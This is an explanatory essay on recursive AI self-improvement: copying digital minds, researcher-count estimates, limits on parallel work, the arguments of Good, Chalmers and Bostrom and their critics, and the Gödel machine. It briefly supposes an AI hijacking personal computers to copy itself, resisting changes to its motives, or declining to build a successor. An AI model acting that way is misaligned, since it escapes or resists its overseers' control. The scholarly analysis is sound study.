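Copying a software mind takes only a file transfer, and the copy starts with everything the original knew, whereas a person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive research. The number of copies depends on the available hardware. In 2012, Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked personal computers as skilfully as the best malware authors.

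OpenAI has since run nearly that many agents on its own machines. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the company announced in September 2026 that a group of 10,000 agents had found a mathematical singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

More hardware can also improve a single mind. Sotala suggests that extra parallel processing could act like a larger working memory, letting the mind consider more in each decision. Human working memory holds four or five items, and people can't expand it by adding hardware. AI developers keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

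Running a copy takes chips that have other uses, so a copy is not free. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that owners will keep copying a digital worker until one more copy would earn only enough to cover the cost of running it.

### Editing and going back

A digital mind could make thousands of altered copies of itself, test them for a long time, keep the best and delete the rest. Better algorithms can improve performance more than better hardware does. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms.

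Both lists also include new mental modules. People recognise faces effortlessly because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. A mind with similar machinery for computer code would have a large advantage over human programmers. Developers have achieved something like this by training models on code, without designing a module.

Deliberately editing a mind requires understanding it, and Sotala notes that several of the advantages shrink if minds are hard to modify. Today's models are hard to edit this way because nobody can read most of what they have learned. Trial and error still works on them, but every trial takes compute. Editing a mind's motives carries a further risk, because the altered mind may no longer want to undo the change.

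Restoring a mind to an earlier state requires no such understanding. Sotala describes a proposal to save an upload while it is rested and motivated, and to replace it with that snapshot whenever it tires. Language models have a comparable problem in long sessions. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), agents working on programming and research tasks made less and less progress as their sessions grew. A team that kept its sessions for another 30 proposals per agent gained only 1.4%. Resetting the sessions helped, and on one problem a team that reset them finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that did not. A reset erases whatever the agent learned since the snapshot and did not write down.

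### Sharing what one copy learns

Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases every hour, so that each copy knew what all the others had just learned. He added that this needs a standard format for memories, which the first brain emulations would lack.

Today's agents can do only part of this. Their weights normally stay fixed while they work, so what an agent learns on the job is held as text in its session. It can share its notes, code and experimental results with other copies, which can read them immediately. To give every copy a lasting skill, developers usually have to train the model further. Each new copy then starts with that skill.

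Sharing everything is not always best. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising teams of AI research agents, on tasks that included speeding up programs for AI chips. On those programs, teams that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced code with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than agents exploring independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than teams that shared without specialising. Agents that read all of each other's results may settle on the same idea too early.

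### Copies with the same goals

Large human groups have trouble acting together even when everyone would benefit, because each member gains by leaving the work to others. Bostrom expected a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid this problem.

Identical programs may still have conflicting goals. Two copies of a selfish man would each want the same house for himself. Sotala therefore warns that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now, and that in that case copying might leave each of them poor.

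Agents that share a goal still have to divide the work and keep track of one another, which can make larger groups less efficient. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested language models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping one another. When the number of agents rose from 10 to 20, most models completed more tasks in total, but nearly all became less efficient. The efficiency score fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, apparently because agents could not process all the requests in time. Newer models may coordinate better.

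### Twenty million researchers

Copying means that the first AI system to match an expert researcher would not remain a single researcher for long. Chan and colleagues estimated how many a developer could run. They put OpenAI's inference compute at about 10^13 tokens a day. For one researcher's working day they used a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote, on average, 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the one by the other gives

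10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or twenty million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher-day to take ten times more or fewer tokens, which gives a range from two million to two hundred million. The leading companies now employ thousands.

The method comes from Epoch AI, which had estimated OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. Epoch measured a person's workday in tokens in two ways. The first used the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, typically 100,000 to a million, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day.

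| How a day's work was measured | Tokens per worker-day | Tokens available per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research benchmark, central figure | 500,000 | 10 trillion | 20 million |
| The same, with ten times more tokens | 5 million | 10 trillion | 2 million |
| The same, with ten times fewer tokens | 50,000 | 10 trillion | 200 million |
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 19 trillion | 80 million |
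| Software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million | 19 trillion | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI combined the results of its two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It counted workers only for tasks that AI could already do.

Chan and colleagues are counting researchers who do not exist yet, so they also have to assume that an expert-level system will need about as much computation to run as today's systems. This could be wrong, because the expert-level system might be a larger model that needs more computation for each token, or it might have to reason at greater length and so use more tokens for each day's work. If computation per token and tokens per day's work were both ten times higher, the workforce would shrink a hundredfold, to 200,000. That is below the stated range but still far more researchers than any AI company employs.

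Prices give some reason for caution. Epoch AI used a price of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra would cost $15 million, or $50 per million. Prices include a profit margin, so the newer model may not cost five times as much to run. Once models reach a given level of ability, the cost of running them at that level also falls quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware. The first expert-level researchers might therefore be scarce and expensive, then become plentiful some months later.

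The estimate also assumes that OpenAI devotes all its inference compute to research, leaving none for customers. Actual research use is much smaller. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human labour. An hour of agent running time is not necessarily equivalent to an hour of human work.

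The conversion from tokens to researcher-days is hard to interpret, as the Navier-Stokes proof shows. Willison's figure of 300 billion tokens is for that project. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, it equals 600,000 researcher-days, or about 2,400 years at 250 working days a year. OpenAI needed less than a week, from 1 to 6 September, including a computer check of the proof. But we can't infer from the token count whether one mathematician would have succeeded in 2,400 years, or whether a hundred agents would have been enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that nobody attempted a run with a single agent. Human researchers also did some of the coordination, by choosing which version of the problem each group received and carrying insights between groups.

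### Why more researchers may not mean proportionally faster research

A manufacturer that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many goods, but a second research team that rediscovers what the first one found adds almost nothing. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) starts from this difference. Extra researchers, human or machine, speed up progress only if the research can be split into different useful tasks that can be done at the same time and whose results can be combined.

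Trammell gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them, test them and then start again from what they learned. AI research also includes training runs and experiments in which later computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they do not shorten the sequence of computations within each one.

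Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that Sotala also uses, shows how much this can matter. If a fraction f of a job can be split among n workers and the rest must be done in order, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose 5% of a research project must be done in sequence. A hundred workers would then finish it about 17 times as fast as one worker. Twenty million would finish it only about 20 times as fast, which is the limit for any number of workers. They could take on many more projects, or a larger one, in the same time, but that would help less if each important advance depended on the last.

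Nobody can avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion adjustable numbers, each simplified to a 0 or a 1. Such a model has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and just storing them with today's technology would require a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

Trammell concludes that only so many researchers can be useful at any moment, and that better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this limit. If those tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the limit never holds back progress. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being researched, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell thinks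 automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion. He also expects a large one-time gain from the switch to AI researchers, who start with the same knowledge and can read each other's logs without years of training.

Experiments mostly find diminishing returns from adding agents to a team. *Avalon-M1* reports that Anthropic tested teams of up to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks, and that scores rose more slowly as the teams grew. It also reports that coordination helps stronger agents less. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that extra agents at first made each agent more efficient, but coordination overhead eventually exceeded the gains.

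*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for the score of a team of AI research agents. The score, out of 100, is 100g/(g + 1), where g grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. With one plausible choice of constants, a team of 100 agents that scored 50 would score about 67 if it grew to 10,000. The formula assumes diminishing returns, so a good fit is only weak evidence that returns diminish.

Trammell proposed giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed problem in AI research and measuring their progress. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* contains a similar experiment on a small scale. Four agents in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them, but did no better on the fourth, improving the training of a small language model, which is the task most like AI R&D. One result with four agents is weak evidence about four million, but it counts somewhat against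 the assumption that doubling the workforce always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

Copies also share their mistakes. If a hundred independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw, at least one will almost certainly find it, but a hundred copies with the same blind spot may all miss it. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls the similarity of present copies a severe limitation, but he thinks further training could eventually make a team of AI systems more varied than a human team of the same size.

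The workforce figure also treats researchers as interchangeable. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, a system slightly below the best humans might add little however many copies a developer ran, which weakens the case for an explosion driven by numbers. But the case for an explosion driven by better minds becomes stronger, because every copy would receive any improvement in ability, and even a modest one could be worth more than a large increase in numbers.

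### Speed and intelligence

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked whether faster or more numerous minds would amount to more intelligence. He imagined a society of software minds with a growing supply of compute, and considered how that society would look to its members and to ordinary humans outside it.

Suppose the extra compute speeds up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally, so that their history runs enormously faster but no one becomes more intelligent. The inhabitants notice no change inside the simulation, because everything around them keeps pace with their thoughts. If they can look out at the physical world, they see it slow down, and humans seem slower but no less clever. Humans looking in see events speed up and soon become too fast to follow, although for a while they can record them and play them back in slow motion.

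If the compute goes into additional minds instead, each individual stays as intelligent as before. The society may produce more inventions a year, and an outsider who saw it as a single organism might think it was becoming more intelligent. Hutter compares this to an ant colony, which seems more intelligent than an ant. But he is unsure how far the effect extends, and he sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and its quality. Much the same would apply to twenty million AI researchers.

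An AI laboratory with very fast researchers is closer to a third case, in which the minds speed up but their surroundings do not. The minds can think longer about each observation, so they should make better decisions. But they also receive less new information per hour of their own time, and Hutter suspected that thought can extract only so much from limited information. If only the surroundings speed up, the minds have more information for each decision but less time to consider it.

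Whether extra speed can make a mind more intelligent depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the best strategy cannot improve on it by thinking faster. Chess also has a best strategy, but finding it would take far too much computation, so a faster program can keep improving. Research seems more like chess, although extra thought cannot replace a missing experimental result.

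Speed alone could in principle make progress keep accelerating, even if no AI researcher were cleverer than a human. Hutter gives an argument for this that he traces to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. If human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, AI researchers of equal ability will also need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, and Sotala points out that the time needed to build the computers could stop the process much earlier.

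A rise in intelligence might be harder for humans to recognise than a rise in speed. Hutter expected the activities of far more intelligent minds to become incomprehensible to humans, and perhaps to look like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does. If humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, the machines would differ from them mainly in speed and information, and people could still understand recordings of their activities. Hutter doubted that humans are that close to the limit but could not rule it out.

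Hutter also considered an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed amount of compute, even if algorithms improved. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, consider a software-driven explosion possible. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hutter meant a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, while Chan and colleagues mean years of AI progress compressed into months. Hutter did not support his judgement with a calculation, and in 2012 he had no measurements of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute an AI system needs.

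## The argument from one superhuman designer to an explosion

Good took only a few sentences of his 1965 paper to get from the first ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion. The full argument needs five premises, and he stated only the first three:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
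3. A machine that is better at design than its makers can improve on their best design, which is the machine itself.
4. (Unstated) Each new machine can improve on itself in turn, by enough to carry the series far beyond human intelligence.
5. (Unstated) The machines use this ability, and use it quickly.

The first three premises yield one better machine. An explosion follows only if the fourth premise is also true, and most of the later dispute is about that premise.

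### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers restated the argument using his three grades of machine: AI (at least human level), AI+ (more intelligent than any human) and AI++ (superintelligence).

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise assumes no defeaters, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban. Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks a guess of years would not be unreasonable. He supports the first premise with his arguments from brain emulation and evolution.

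The second premise depends on how people create the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and they have produced more capable models this way for years. An opponent could still argue that nothing can be more intelligent than humans, or that humans can design systems as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Chalmers finds both ideas implausible but does not rule them out.

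He argues for the third premise by mathematical induction. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator. If every system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same proportion, the series will eventually reach a system that counts as AI++. This assumes the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis is a precise form of Good's fourth premise.

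The thesis needs to hold only for enough generations to reach AI++. The series could even start below human level, with a system that had little general intelligence but was good at improving itself.

Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely thing to stop the series. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might conclude that a more intelligent successor was not in their interests. When he discussed a possible ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed the American government would not try one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such systems first.

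### Gains that add up and gains that do not

Chalmers also describes how the proportionality thesis could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that series with one in which every generation gains 10%. The human creator scores 100 in both.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
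|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

Both series keep improving forever. The first has no upper limit and reaches a hundred times the creator's score in generation 49. The second never reaches 122, a score the first passes in its third generation. Someone can therefore accept that every machine will design a better one and still deny that superintelligence will ever exist.

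Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling. If each generation's gain were 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the score would grow without limit, but it would take more than 600 generations to double.

The time each generation takes matters as much as the size of the gain. At two years per generation, the constant series would take 98 years to increase a hundredfold. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes the same point with a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner does not suddenly become unimaginably rich.

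Chalmers gets a much faster result by adding Solomonoff's speed argument, in which each doubling of speed halves the time to the next doubling. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. If the gains in intelligence halved each time, the machines would still become immensely fast in that time, but their intelligence score would be only 121. Chalmers thinks such machines would have at least some of the effects of an explosion.

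All these percentages depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a score rises by 10% each generation, its logarithm rises by the same number of points each time, so the logarithm's percentage gain keeps shrinking. The proportionality thesis is then true on one scale and false on the other for the same machines. Chalmers therefore limits his argument to scales that roughly match people's intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions are not much help in deciding whether a gain was 10% or 5%.

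His evidence for the thesis is also weak. He points out that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that gains will stay large over many generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And Turing's computers could not design anything, so they are not evidence that better designers produce better designers.

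These objections are sound, but they came late. Chalmers had named the proportionality thesis as perhaps the most promising target for critics. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on *The Singularity*, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

### Design effort and difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* splits the problem into two quantities that might be easier to estimate:

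rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Once the system does most of the design work itself, optimisation power should rise with its intelligence. If the two rise in proportion, the result depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

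- If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same number of units each year.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.
- If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.

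Bostrom's worked example is of the last kind and reaches infinity after 18 months. He justifies falling recalcitrance with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that, with software improvements included, the capacity of computer systems has doubled about every 18 months while human design effort stayed roughly constant. The same effort would then add twice as much capacity per month after each doubling, so each unit of capacity would take half as much effort as before.

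Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double chip capacity rose eighteen-fold. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He expects machines to have the same trouble because they would be looking for the same ideas.

This correction weakens Bostrom's model less than it seems to. There were 21 or 22 doublings in those 43 years, so each one took about 14% more research than the one before. If machines had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated as long as each doubling made them more than about 14% more productive, even though ideas kept getting harder to find. If each doubling had made them twice as productive, for example, it would have taken only about 57% as long as the last. If each had made them only 10% more productive, it would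 have taken about 4% longer than the last.

Bostrom's model therefore depends mainly on how much better at research a machine becomes when it gets more capacity. Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

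Bostrom offers other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly simplify the first brain emulation, train a system on the whole Library of Congress or move it to better hardware. Thorstad accepts that such steps could bring fast early gains, but he sees no reason to think that the gains would continue. Bostrom also suggests that only one clever insight might be missing, which is possible, but he gives no evidence for it.

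### What human evolution suggests about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, the reaction grows by itself.

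In Fermi's reactor, this average, k, was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction between an AI system that can benefit quickly from rewriting its own software or renting more computers and one that has to wait for new chip factories.

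He describes three possible outcomes. With k below 1, the improvements die out in an "intelligence fizzle". With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth much as earlier technologies did. With k well above 1 and short delays, an explosion occurs.

The argument for a fizzle is that many problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. Suppose a system's ability is the base-10 logarithm of the work put into it. A million units of work give it an ability of 6. If it puts 6 more units of work into itself, its ability rises to about 6.000003, and further rounds add almost nothing.

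Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence against this. Natural selection is a slow and wasteful designer. A mutation that gives its bearers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of half a million, spreading takes about 875 generations. Yet in roughly five million years, selection produced modern humans from the ape-like *Australopithecus*, and the fossil record does not suggest that each improvement took far longer than the last. The human brain also needed to become only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

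A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, any mutation that made the brain more efficient should have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better "algorithms" must have made extra brain tissue more useful.

Natural selection stayed much the same as a designer while the brains it produced improved, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would apply more intelligence to each successive version. Yudkowsky argues that if a constant designer made steady progress, an improving one should progress faster and faster, provided that it is capable enough to get started.

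This is better evidence than the Turing example because it covers a long series of improvements. It still has several weaknesses, most of which Yudkowsky discusses:

- Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, which could hide a rise in difficulty. He replies that the rise can't have been extreme, because mutations with very small advantages rarely spread at all.
- Evolution rewards having more descendants, which is different from being good at designing minds. John von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky uses as his example of extreme human intelligence, had one child.
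- Much of what humans can do that chimpanzees can't may come from language, which allowed knowledge to accumulate. A species can make that gain only once. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely past this threshold, since AI systems might be able to pass complete skills to one another.
- Evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky, which also weakens Chalmers's evolutionary argument. Yudkowsky argues that any very improbable steps should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, and that the time since *Australopithecus* is too short to contain one.

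The evidence also ends at the human level. It makes a fizzle just above that level look less likely, because nothing known about brains suggests that the difficulty rises steeply at that exact point. But Yudkowsky himself says that the data provide very little information about the size of the returns, so they can't distinguish a modest acceleration from an explosion.

### Whether fast growth can last

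Thorstad argues against a strong version of the thesis, in which intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until machines exceed the average human by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth and projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and its growth is slowing.

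One reply is that accelerating growth has a long history. In 2020, David Roodman found that estimates of world economic output over thousands of years fit an accelerating curve of the same general kind, which makes a further acceleration less extraordinary. But the population model also fitted the past well, and a larger economy need not contain more intelligent minds.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, if machines cannot speed up a tenth of the work, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. They often find one, but this isn't guaranteed. Even if the bottleneck in this example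 remained, AI progress would be ten times faster, which is an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, so the bottleneck would rule out only the more extreme claims.

Thorstad is right that growth must eventually slow, since transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom and chip factories cost billions of dollars. MIRI compares this limit to the heat of a supernova, which is finite but still deadly to anyone nearby. The argument depends on how far above the human level the physical limits are, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had already come close to them.

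Thorstad's most quantitative objection is based on a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, computing power would have to grow far faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

For chess and Go, this result partly reflects the study's use of Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. So when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent improve exponentially. Someone who measured progress by those odds would get the opposite of Thorstad's result from the same games.

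Neither scale is clearly the right measure of intelligence, and Thorstad reasonably asks his opponents to propose a better one. For this argument, they only need to know how much more AI research a system gets done when it improves, which doesn't require a measure of intelligence in general.

### Whether a mind can do it alone

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet makes the more basic objection that intelligence does not belong to a single mind that could improve itself in isolation. He argues that a brain depends on a body, an environment, an education and a culture, and that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI. He concludes that an individual AI will be no more able than an individual human to create something greater than itself.

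He supports this partly with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to explain why the theorem hardly matters. Someone who considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely will still give heads a 50% chance after a thousand heads in a row. An 18th-century rule instead gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, which is 1,001/1,002 after a thousand heads.

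The second method would do worse in a world without patterns, but the real world has them. It works for coins with any bias, and a human does even better by noticing other patterns, such as alternating heads and tails. Some methods are therefore more general than others in the real world. The theorem does not prevent machines from being more general than humans, just as it did not prevent humans from being more general than chimpanzees.

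Chollet also argues that if intelligence gave people great power, those with the highest IQs would have solved the major outstanding problems, and mostly they have not. MIRI replies that humans are all very similar, and that no genius ever had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed the best human players. No human could have rediscovered centuries of Go strategy alone, so the limits of individual humans are a poor guide to the limits of machines.

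The example is less convincing as a model of AI research. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself, and the rules of Go determined the winner as soon as each game ended. Researchers often have to train a model before they know whether an idea works, which takes time and compute.

Chollet's point about civilisation exposes a gap in Good's third premise. Large groups build AI systems, so a machine that surpassed every individual might still be unable to improve on the group's best design. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) make a related distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using technology. They note that human intelligence has not changed much, which suggests that most of the growth in human power came from techne.

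MIRI replies that human groups combine their intelligence badly. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who discussed their moves on an online forum. A better answer is that developers could run many copies of the machine. From the first day, the copies could use much of civilisation's technical knowledge and tools, including the same libraries, software and computers as the people they replaced.

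Thinking still can't speed up some parts of the process. In an AI Podcast interview, François Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His essay uses science as an example, which he thinks has progressed at a linear rate for decades. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy, but he broadly agrees about recent science. He blames human bureaucracy and expects a single unified agent to avoid the problem. His reply for MIRI offers little evidence for that explanation, and the increasing difficulty of research would explain the same facts.

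Yudkowsky also guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, AI progress might speed up only fifty times, so he concedes that bottlenecks would waste most of the extra speed. Chollet accepts that the loop exists, but the two disagree about how much acceleration remains after the bottlenecks.

### The premise that needs measurement

Recent philosophical replies to the sceptics defend a weaker thesis than the one Thorstad attacks. *rebooting the singularity* announces a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author. The paper defines the singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research, with no mention of minds orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but considers it credible that recursive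 self-improvement could soon change AI systems' abilities enough to matter for safety.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that AI progresses linearly from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. If that is right, there may never be a system that clearly fits the first step of Chalmers's argument, but the version of his argument that doesn't assume a single scale of intelligence could still apply.

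The argument shows, without any data, that if each generation of a system improves on the last by at least a fixed proportion, and nothing stops it from creating successors, the systems will eventually pass any given level of ability. Anyone who accepts the first superhuman designer but rejects superintelligence must therefore expect the gains to shrink quickly or something to stop the series. Logic alone can't show that the gains will stay large, or that the process will take years rather than centuries.

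Both depend on Good's fourth premise, which researchers can now start to measure. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Holding their other estimates fixed, they calculate that if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, AI progress would keep accelerating without more human labour or compute. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since coding agents arrived is lower, at about 9%, but they find evidence that it has been rising.

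## How a program could improve itself or build its successor

Good's fourth premise, that each machine can improve on itself, doesn't specify a method. Researchers have worked on three. A program can rewrite its own code once it has proved that the change will help. It can try out changes and keep those that do well on a test. Or it can help train a new model that replaces it, which is the method AI companies mainly rely on.

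### Seed AI and the Gödel machine

In 2001, Yudkowsky used the name "seed AI" for a program that starts with modest abilities and improves itself from there. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that such a program would get better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. A chess program that learns from its games plays better after a million of them but still learns in the same way, whereas a seed AI could change how it learns. According to the same paper, no system in use has convincingly done this.

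The most exact design for such a program is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*. It is a computer running software with two parts. One part works on whatever problem the machine faces, and the other searches for proofs. The software also contains a list of axioms, which cover:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next;
- what the designers know about the environment;
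- the machine's own initial code;
- the utility function, which is the quantity to maximise, such as the total reward over the rest of the machine's life, minus the cost of computing.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since it is possible to write a program that prints its own text.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs. Each has an initial probability P, and in round i it may run for up to 2^i × P steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in round 3 and 128 steps in round 10, so every program eventually gets as much time as it needs.
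2. Each small program can write a replacement for the machine's software and build up a proof about it. It can add only axioms, direct observations of the machine's state, and theorems that follow from earlier lines, so no invalid step can enter the proof.
3. A checking routine looks for one kind of theorem, which states that switching to the replacement at a given time will yield more utility than continuing with the present software.
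4. If the routine finds that theorem in time, it hands control to the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that any such switch is the best one available, assuming that the axioms are consistent. Keeping the present software includes continuing to search for better replacements, so a proof that switching is better also proves that it is better than waiting for another replacement.

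This theorem describes the switches that the machine makes, but it does not guarantee that it will ever make one. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove with its axioms, time and memory. He adds that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. But engineers routinely adopt unproven improvements after testing them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which proof seems hopeless. A new tool for running tests may help one programming agent and confuse another, depending on what the underlying model learned in training, and nobody has axioms from which a machine could work out the effect.

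### The Löbian obstacle

Proof-based improvement has another problem that would remain even if the machine had good axioms and unlimited time. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain it using a simpler agent that has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component suggests alternatives, and the agent accepts one only if it comes with a valid proof that it is at least as good as the default.

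Suppose the component suggests building a successor of the same design. The agent can reason as follows:

1. The successor will depart from its own default only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good.
2. If everything the successor can prove is true, the alternative really will be at least as good.
3. The successor is therefore safe to build.

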